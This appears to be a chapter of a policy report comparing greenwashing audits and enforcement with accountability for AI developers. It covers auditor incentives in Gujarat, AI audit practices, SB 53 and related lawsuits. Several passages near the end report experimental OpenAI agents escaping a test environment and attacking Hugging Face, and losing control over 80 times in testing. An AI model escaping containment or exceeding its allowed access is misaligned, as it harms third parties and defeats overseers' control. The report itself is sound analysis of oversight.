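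The control group was essential. Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without AI would complete the three tasks, almost twice the real figure. If Hong and colleagues had tested only the AI group and used the forecast as their baseline, they would have concluded that AI cut the success rate by more than half.

The trial also had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished. Its finding of "no significant difference" makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

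The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. Developers have since released much more capable ones, and people have had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A developer that cited it as proof that a new model was harmless would be making much the same mistake as a forest project that kept a ten-year-old baseline. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and didn't require them to obtain materials, so it didn't test whether anyone could carry out the whole process alone.

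The 6.6% figure is still useful as a starting point, but a new trial would need its own control group because participants and online resources change. A third group using an older downloadable model could help separate what the new model adds from what AI in general contributes. The trial would need roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a rate as low as the one in the first trial.

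## Checking certificates and auditors: the record of eco-labels

Carbon project developers chose and paid the auditors who approved their baselines. Under most eco-labels, companies also choose and pay their auditors, so a label is only as reliable as the system for checking the companies that use it.

### How a label works

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies wood and paper from responsibly managed forests, and the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies palm oil. Their systems are similar:

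1. Members write the standard. In the FSC, environmental, social and business interests each hold a third of the votes. The RSPO's members include growers, manufacturers, banks and campaign groups.
2. An accreditation body decides which audit firms may issue certificates, and observes some of their audits. Both labels use ASI, which the FSC originally set up.
3. A company that wants the label chooses one of these audit firms and pays it.
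4. The auditors read records, interview people and visit a sample of sites. A certificate lasts five years, with a check every year.
5. If the auditors find a serious breach, the company usually has about three months to correct it before they suspend the certificate.

### What two labels achieved

Companies that already behave well find it easier to get certified, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified forests would overstate the label's effect. The better studies compare places that were similar before certification.

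Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) did this for Indonesian logging areas in *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*. From 2000 to 2008, FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points, and villagers had fewer respiratory infections. It had no significant effect on fires, and it slightly increased the area of small gaps in the forest. In Mexico, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no significant effect on deforestation at all, as they report in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*

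Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues estimated in *Effect of Oil Palm Sustainability Certification on Deforestation and Fire in Indonesia* (2018) that certification by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) cut forest loss on plantations by a third, from 9.8% to 6.6% a year. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on clearing in peatlands. Most certified plantations also had little forest left to protect. By 2015, certified plantations together held less than 1% of the forest remaining on Indonesia's oil palm plantations. These results don't cover the stricter rules on clearing forest and peat that the RSPO adopted in 2018.

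So both labels have done some measurable good, but neither guarantees it. A buyer would need to know which harm the label reduced and where.

### When labels compete

Industries sometimes respond to a demanding label by creating their own. The American paper industry launched the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the 1990s, soon after campaigners and businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council. Fischer and Lyon (2014) modelled this kind of rivalry in *Competing Environmental Labels* and found that two labels can do less for the environment than the campaigners' label alone, even if both are perfectly accurate.

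Suppose 40 companies each cut pollution by 10 tonnes to earn a strict label, 400 tonnes in total. Their industry then introduces a label that requires only 3 tonnes. If 25 of the companies switch to it and 30 new ones join, the total cut falls to 15 × 10 + 55 × 3 = 315 tonnes. If 60 new companies join instead, it rises to 405. A weak label can therefore increase the total cut if it attracts enough companies that would otherwise have done nothing.

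Competition can also raise standards. Overdevest (2010), in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes*, describes how public comparisons with the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) pushed the industry's program to tighten its rules. The pressure depended on critics who read both standards closely, since most shoppers see only the logos.

### The Gujarat trial

Even a strict standard fails if the auditor doesn't apply it honestly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test whether changing the auditor's incentives would help (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

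Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited three times a year, sampled the plant's wastewater and air emissions, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its license. But each plant hired its own auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

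The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
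- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers secretly re-checked a sample of these plants too.

| | Plants that hired their auditors | Plants with assigned auditors |
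|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust, while the re-checks found that 59% did. The cluster of reported readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) suggests that auditors invented figures that would pass without looking too good.

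The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned to than at their other plants. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work.

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, but air pollution was not clearly different. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

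The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

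### What made the auditors honest?

The trial introduced all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Without re-checks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor with no reason to please the plant might invent the figures.

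Some separate evidence supports two parts of the new system, pay for accuracy and re-checks. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations, after falling for most of the previous year. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants outside the new system. Neither comparison was randomized, so something else could have caused these changes.

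Re-checking a fifth of auditors' visits can be a serious threat to those who fake their results. If each visit has a 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who fakes ten visits has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that an engineer will repeat at least one of them. The threat would weaken if the engineers started taking bribes too, and that could take more than two years to happen.

### The same questions for AI

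The table compares the reformed Gujarat audits with three kinds of check on AI developers.

| Check | Who chooses and pays | Access | Publication | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed Gujarat audit | Chosen at random, paid by a central fund | Plant visits and pollution samples | Report goes to the regulator | Pollution is within legal limits |
| Outside testing before release | Usually the developer chooses; developers, charities or governments pay | Mostly the model's answers, for days or weeks | Depends on the contract | Testers found no serious problem in what they tested |
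| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer | Company records, staff and procedures | The certificate is public, but usually not the full audit report | The company has a system for managing AI risks |
| Illinois SB 315 audit, from 2028 | The developer | All necessary materials | The developer must publish a redacted report | The developer has substantially complied with the law |

None of the three AI checks has both random assignment and routine re-checks, and in most cases the developer picks its own evaluator.

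### Outside testing and its terms

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers. They worked under confidential contracts that differed from one test to the next, and they needed the developer's goodwill to see its next model.

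The contracts may also limit what evaluators can say. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cutting material from reports to protect confidential information.

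A publicly funded auditor doesn't have to please a paying client, but companies can still deny it access to their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing by the UK's government-funded AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

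Some recent pilots have been more thorough. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining how it monitors its AI agents. According to Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI removed large parts of their 61-page report, and the public got only a summary.

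OpenAI then invited Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, to place six evaluators in the company for four months. By early December the two sides were arguing about the terms. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the agreement, which is a good reason to publish the scope of an assessment before it starts.

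### A certificate for management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages AI. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. The company hires its own certifier, as it does for ISO 14001, ISO's environmental management standard.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certificate from the audit firm Schellman. The certificate is evidence of organized risk management, but the standard doesn't set a maximum level of danger for a model. A company could follow all its procedures and still release something harmful, so the certificate is weak evidence against decoupling of means from ends.

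AI certificates have also begun to multiply. Schellman's chief executive describes a newer one, AIUC-1 (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). It includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents, which a management certificate leaves out. Customers who ask only whether a product is "certified" would miss this difference, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever certificate is easier to get.

### What Illinois will require

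Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, became law in July 2026 with support from Anthropic and OpenAI. From 2028, it requires yearly audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

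The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law requires the auditor to be free of certain specified conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Cooley (2026), but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. If a harsh report made an auditor 40 percentage points more likely to lose a $1 million contract for the following year, honesty would cost it $400,000 in expected income. Gujarat's old system also had rules against dishonest auditors, but they failed under this kind of pressure.

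The law's access rules are stronger than those for most voluntary tests. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), it ensures that auditors can see all necessary materials. Auditors must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out its safety framework.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. DLA Piper reads the law as requiring the developer to send the state the redacted version too, with no explicit right for officials to see the full one. Cooley says only that the developer must provide "the audit report". If DLA Piper is right, the regulator could know less than Gujarat's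 did, because the audited company would redact the report before the regulator saw it.

A pass would mean that the developer had substantially complied with the law, which requires it to follow its own safety framework. The law specifies the topics a framework must cover, but the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass and get a better report than a company that missed a more demanding target. Reading the framework first helps readers interpret the audit result.

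### Could AI copy the Gujarat reforms?

Illinois can already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of running the law, and legislators could extend that fee to pay for audits. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise at least $500,000 a year from each company covered. The state, or a body it supervised, could then assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests.

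Brundage and colleagues discuss similar funds, as well as payment by insurers, but don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence on which works best. They want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. They also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a light review from a deep one. The first level is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Several of these researchers work for organizations that carry out AI assessments and could gain from more demand for assessments, though their proposals would also subject such organizations to more scrutiny.

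One obstacle to assigning auditors at random is that there are too few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of the most capable models. Malackowski and Malackowski write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. If one team specializes in biological weapons and another in deception, a lottery could send the wrong team.

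Longer assignments would help, since a new auditor needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complicated industries. A small pool of auditors also makes conflicts of interest more likely, because developers want advice from the same experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends that no organization both provide services to a developer and audit it. Financial auditors learned the danger of combining the two from the energy company Enron, which, before collapsing, paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

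The lack of settled standards is harder to fix. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic meter and a standard way to measure it, so a very different reading ten days later was reason to doubt the auditor. Two honest teams testing an AI model can get different results because they used different settings or because the developer updated the model between tests. A re-check would be fair only if the developer kept an exact copy of the model and the first team recorded its methods in full.

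If audits begin before standards exist, many of the passes could be worthless. In a White House agreement, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing the work. Desai of Schellman correctly objects that the agreement doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, although Schellman sells such audits and would benefit from rules that favored established firms.

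Confidentiality is also a constraint. A full report on how to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to attackers, and each newly assigned auditor would be one more person who could leak the company's secrets. These risks justify withholding material from the public, but not from the auditor. In one of its reviews of Anthropic, METR read the complete version of a safety document and then stated publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on the company's own account of what it had left out.

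## What regulators have penalized, and what they had to prove

An honest auditor can expose a false claim, but only a regulator, prosecutor or court can penalize the company for it. Authorities have imposed most greenwashing penalties under general laws against deception, and what they have to prove depends on the law they use.

### Four legal routes

| Route | What the authority has to show | Is intent required? |
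|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | Usually not |
| Securities law | A false statement or misleading omission about something a reasonable investor would consider important | Under some provisions; under others, carelessness is enough |
| Advertising codes, such as the UK's | Very little, because the advertiser has to produce evidence for its claim | No |
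| Criminal fraud | A scheme to obtain money or property through an important falsehood, proved beyond reasonable doubt | Yes |

The type of case that is easiest for an authority to bring carries the weakest penalty. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority can make a company withdraw an advertisement but can't fine it. Regulators don't usually have to show that anyone lost money, but investors who sue on their own behalf generally have to prove a loss and connect it to the false statement.

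A true statement can break these laws if the company leaves out something that changes its meaning. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Keurig, which makes single-serve coffee pods, $1.5 million. Keurig had told investors that tests with recycling facilities showed its pods could be effectively recycled. It hadn't mentioned that two of the largest American recycling companies had doubts about recycling the pods and didn't plan to accept them.

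Saying nothing is often safer than disclosing selectively. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company said misleading. Under this rule, a developer that publishes eight reassuring safety tests and hides two bad ones takes a risk that it could avoid by publishing none, unless another law requires it to publish them.

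### Puffery

Companies often argue in their defense that a statement was puffery, meaning praise too general for anyone to rely on as fact. The health insurer Cigna won with this defense in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). It had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules of Medicare, the US public health insurance program. Its share price fell after the government barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. A federal appeals court rejected the investors' case because it considered Cigna's statements too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on.

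Massey Energy, a coal company, tried the same defense and failed. In 2010 an explosion in one of its mines killed 29 people. Massey had called itself a leader in safety, but it had also published accident rates that made it look safer than its industry. In 2012 a federal judge let the investors' lawsuit go ahead, and the case later settled for $265 million. Government investigators had found that the mine had two sets of records, and that some hazards appeared only in the internal set.

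By this reasoning, a developer that says it has "robust safety processes" is probably in Cigna's position, while one that says its safeguards block 99% of attacks is closer to Massey's. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vague wording that the cheap talk index counts against a company. The EU's ban on generic environmental claims removes this advantage for words such as "green", but no equivalent rule covers "safe".

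### Cases that regulators won

| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Its diesel cars were "clean" and met US limits | Software that reduced emissions only during tests | $2.8 billion criminal and $1.5 billion civil penalties in the US (2017) |
| DWS, in the US | It had controls for applying its ESG policy to investments | It hadn't adequately carried out parts of the policy | $19 million (2023) |
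| DWS, in Germany | It was a "leader" in ESG | Its internal practice fell short of its advertising | €25 million (2025) |
| Mercer, Australia | Some of its pension options excluded fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling | The options held shares in dozens of such companies | A$11.3 million (2024) |
| Vanguard, Australia | An "ethically conscious" bond fund screened out certain industries | Nobody had screened about 46% of the fund | A$12.9 million (2024) |
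| Walmart and Kohl's | Textiles were made of bamboo | They were rayon, which manufacturers make from plants using toxic chemicals | $3 million and $2.5 million (2022) |

Researchers at West Virginia University drove Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads in 2013 and reported the next year that they emitted far more nitrogen oxides than laboratory tests had shown. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year before it admitted using software to cheat the laboratory tests. The road tests had revealed the excess emissions, but prosecutors also needed evidence of intent, which they got from employees and internal documents. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for records its staff had destroyed. Its American customers separately received more than $9.5 billion in compensation.

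The Australian regulator could check Mercer's claims without laboratory tests by comparing the list of excluded industries with the list of shares, which included 15 fossil fuel companies, 15 alcohol producers and 19 gambling companies. Vanguard reported its own error, so the regulator didn't have to discover it.

DWS, a German asset manager, came under investigation after its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, said publicly that it had exaggerated its use of ESG criteria. The German case is unusual among those in the table because the fine concerned the word "leader", which sounds like puffery. But prosecutors had searched the company's offices and could compare its advertising with how its staff worked. DWS accepted the fine, so no court had to decide whether "leader" was a statement of fact.

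The bamboo cases depended on what the retailers knew. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception, but it can if the company knew that the agency had already ruled against the same practice in a contested case. The FTC had sent warning letters about bamboo to 78 retailers in 2010, including Walmart and Kohl's. It would have trouble fining an AI developer this way over a claim about catastrophic risk unless it first won a similar case against someone else.

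Most of these cases involved a fairly precise statement that company records contradicted. Regulators choose which cases to bring and prefer those they can prove, so this pattern doesn't show that precise claims are the most misleading. None of the penalties in the table went to a company that did everything it promised but had promised something that didn't help.

Courts have started to accept cases about promises too. In 2024 the District of Columbia's highest court revived a lawsuit over Coca-Cola's sustainability goals, which a lower court had dismissed because it considered the goals merely aspirational. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its aim of carbon neutrality by 2050 while it continued to expand oil and gas production. The judges could assess the promise before 2050 by comparing it with the company's current investments.

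### When a false claim still pays

In Dhanorkar's arithmetic, a misleading claim pays if the gain *G* exceeds *pF*, the chance of a penalty times its size. Suppose a fund manager falsely calls a $1 billion fund "ethical" and can therefore charge an extra 0.2% a year. Over five years the claim earns $10 million. If the chance of being caught is 10% and the fine is $13 million, then

*pF* = 0.10 × $13 million = $1.3 million

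The manager makes an average net profit of $8.7 million. To remove that profit, a regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to about 77% or the fine to $100 million.

The calculation leaves out legal costs, refunds and lost customers. It assumes that the manager is deliberately cheating, which doesn't fit Vanguard's self-reported error. Large fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes if reporting doesn't reduce the fine, because reporting raises *p* to 1.

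### The retreat

US regulators have become less interested in environmental claims. The SEC disbanded its climate and ESG task force in 2024, and in March 2025 it voted to stop defending its climate disclosure rule in court.

Canada took the opposite approach, then partly reversed it. From June 2024, its Competition Act required companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with evidence from an "internationally recognized methodology", which the law didn't define. Fines could reach three times the benefit from the claim, or 3% of worldwide revenue if the benefit couldn't be calculated. A year later, campaign groups and other private parties could also bring cases with a tribunal's permission.

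The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, responded by removing almost everything from its website. The Royal Bank of Canada dropped its sustainable finance target in 2025, citing the new law as one reason. In its November 2025 budget, the government proposed removing the methodology requirement and the private right to bring greenwashing cases. It argued that the rules had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

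These examples don't show that the law silenced honest companies. The Pathways Alliance may have deleted accurate statements because it feared lawsuits, or unsupported ones because it could now be penalized for them, and the empty website doesn't show which. The complaint about the undefined methodology is more convincing, since a company with good evidence couldn't know whether its method would count. A similar rule for AI safety would be worse, because there is no internationally recognized way to measure catastrophic risk.

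### Overstated AI

Most US penalties for misleading claims about AI have been for exaggerating what a product could do. In March 2024 the SEC fined two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but it had never done so.

In a more serious case, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud in April 2025. Saniger had raised over $42 million from investors by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and workers in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand.

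The FTC has been most successful when it could compare an advertised number with test results. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the tool was 53% accurate in tests on general text. Workado had to stop making unsupported accuracy claims but paid no fine.

Another FTC case did involve safety, though not catastrophic risk. Evolv sold AI-powered scanners to schools and said they would detect weapons without flagging harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons and flagged laptops. In one school, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The 2024 settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but again included no fine.

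In December 2025 the FTC canceled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because it now considered the order an unjustified burden on AI innovation. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool. But only four months earlier, the same leadership had finalized the order against Workado, which concerned a false number in an advertisement, so the FTC has apparently not given up on false claims about performance.

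### What California and New York require

Two state laws deal directly with developers' statements about catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

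| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | Same |
| Report with each new model | Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators | Same |
| False statements | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | Same |
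| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Both laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so neither would cover a dangerous model trained with less. A developer counts as large if its revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

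These laws cover some conduct that ordinary deception law doesn't. A large developer can't avoid risk by staying silent, because it has to publish its assessments when it releases a model. It also breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, even if nobody can show that the framework misled a customer. In greenwashing research terms, California has outlawed decoupling policy from practice but not decoupling means from ends, because the developer still decides what its framework promises.

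A developer can also change a promise it finds inconvenient. California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This helps anyone tracking how a promise has changed, but it doesn't stop the developer from weakening the promise.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Some protection is sensible, since an honest evaluation can turn out to be wrong. But it means that a false statement alone isn't enough for a penalty. An investigator would want to know what the developer's staff knew at the time, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Both laws let developers redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but require them to keep the unredacted text for five years, which could help.

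Legislators weakened both laws before they took effect. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the good-faith exception among the late changes to SB 53, along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

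California's amendments also narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text of SB 53, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake.

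### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made what may be the first public allegation under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating, and the company hadn't put them in place.

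OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. This vagueness helped the company because outsiders could prove neither what it had promised nor whether the model could work independently for long periods.

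The Midas Project's second set of allegations is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards assigns any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

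OpenAI says it is confident it complied. It assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach. That answers part of the complaint, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. A reader can check the allegation by searching three public documents for the twelve promised tiers, which makes them about the closest equivalent in AI safety so far to Mercer's list of shares. If the tiers exist in OpenAI's internal records, the company would have broken a duty to publish rather than skipped the assessments.

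California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined in February to confirm or deny any investigation into the first allegation. There seems to be no public record of a penalty or court ruling under SB 53 as of early December 2026.

### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued OpenAI on November 16.

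The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading its customers and the public about safety. OpenAI had given assurances that it closely monitored its models and tested them in secure environments they couldn't break out of. According to the complaint, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

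OpenAI will have a chance to answer these allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) includes a statement in which the company objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's assurances were true. A better defense would be that the company never promised perfect containment. The exact wording of the assurances will therefore matter, as will what employees knew when the company published them. The state may have trouble finding out what they knew, because it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

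The complaint's cover cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, so the state can challenge OpenAI's assurances without proving that the attack was a catastrophic risk.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes how the complaint disputes OpenAI's assurances that its products are reliable. It cites a study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers to questions about world events contained errors or misrepresented the news. The study covered several companies' chatbots, so the figure isn't ChatGPT's error rate. OpenAI could also argue that "reliable" is puffery.

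Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the accusations resemble those Meta had recently settled. The states share lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

### A fine worth 26 minutes of revenue

SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer is $500 million a year. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of that, or about 17.5 hours of revenue. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at over $20 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Canada's maximum penalty, 3% of worldwide revenue, would be $600 million on $20 billion.

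A single $1 million fine can't deter a violation worth more than $1 million, even if the state catches every one. If releasing a model two weeks early brings in an extra $50 million, the developer would need to expect at least 50 separate fines before the delay became cheaper. The total penalty therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. A court that counted every missing risk tier for OpenAI's three releases separately could find twelve violations and impose $12 million in fines, but one that counted each release once could impose only $3 million.

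California's older consumer law could lead to much larger penalties. It allows at most $2,500 per violation but sets no overall maximum, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A judge might count OpenAI's safety statements differently, since probably far fewer people have read them than have seen an advertisement for a medical product.

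The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack. If OpenAI had to pause experiments until it could show that its test environments were secure, the delay would probably cost it far more than SB 53's maximum fine.

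## How markets, customers and rivals respond to exposure

A company can lose more than the fine when someone exposes a misleading claim, because investors may sell its shares and customers may leave. If that extra loss is *L*, then in Dhanorkar's arithmetic the claim pays when *G* > *p*(*F* + *L*), so a large *L* could make up for small fines. Researchers have mostly estimated *L* from share prices, with results ranging from about zero to several times the fine.

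### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to any scandal. An event study tries to remove those movements by estimating what the price would have done anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − predicted return

The prediction comes from how the shares moved with the market in the months before the news. Suppose a company's shares usually rise or fall 1.2 times as much as the market, and on Monday a newspaper accuses the company of greenwashing.

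| Day | Market | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1.0% | +1.2% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Tuesday | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Wednesday | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.3% | −0.3% |

The abnormal returns add up to −2.8%, although the share itself fell only about 2.2%. Published studies usually also adjust their predictions for differences such as company size.

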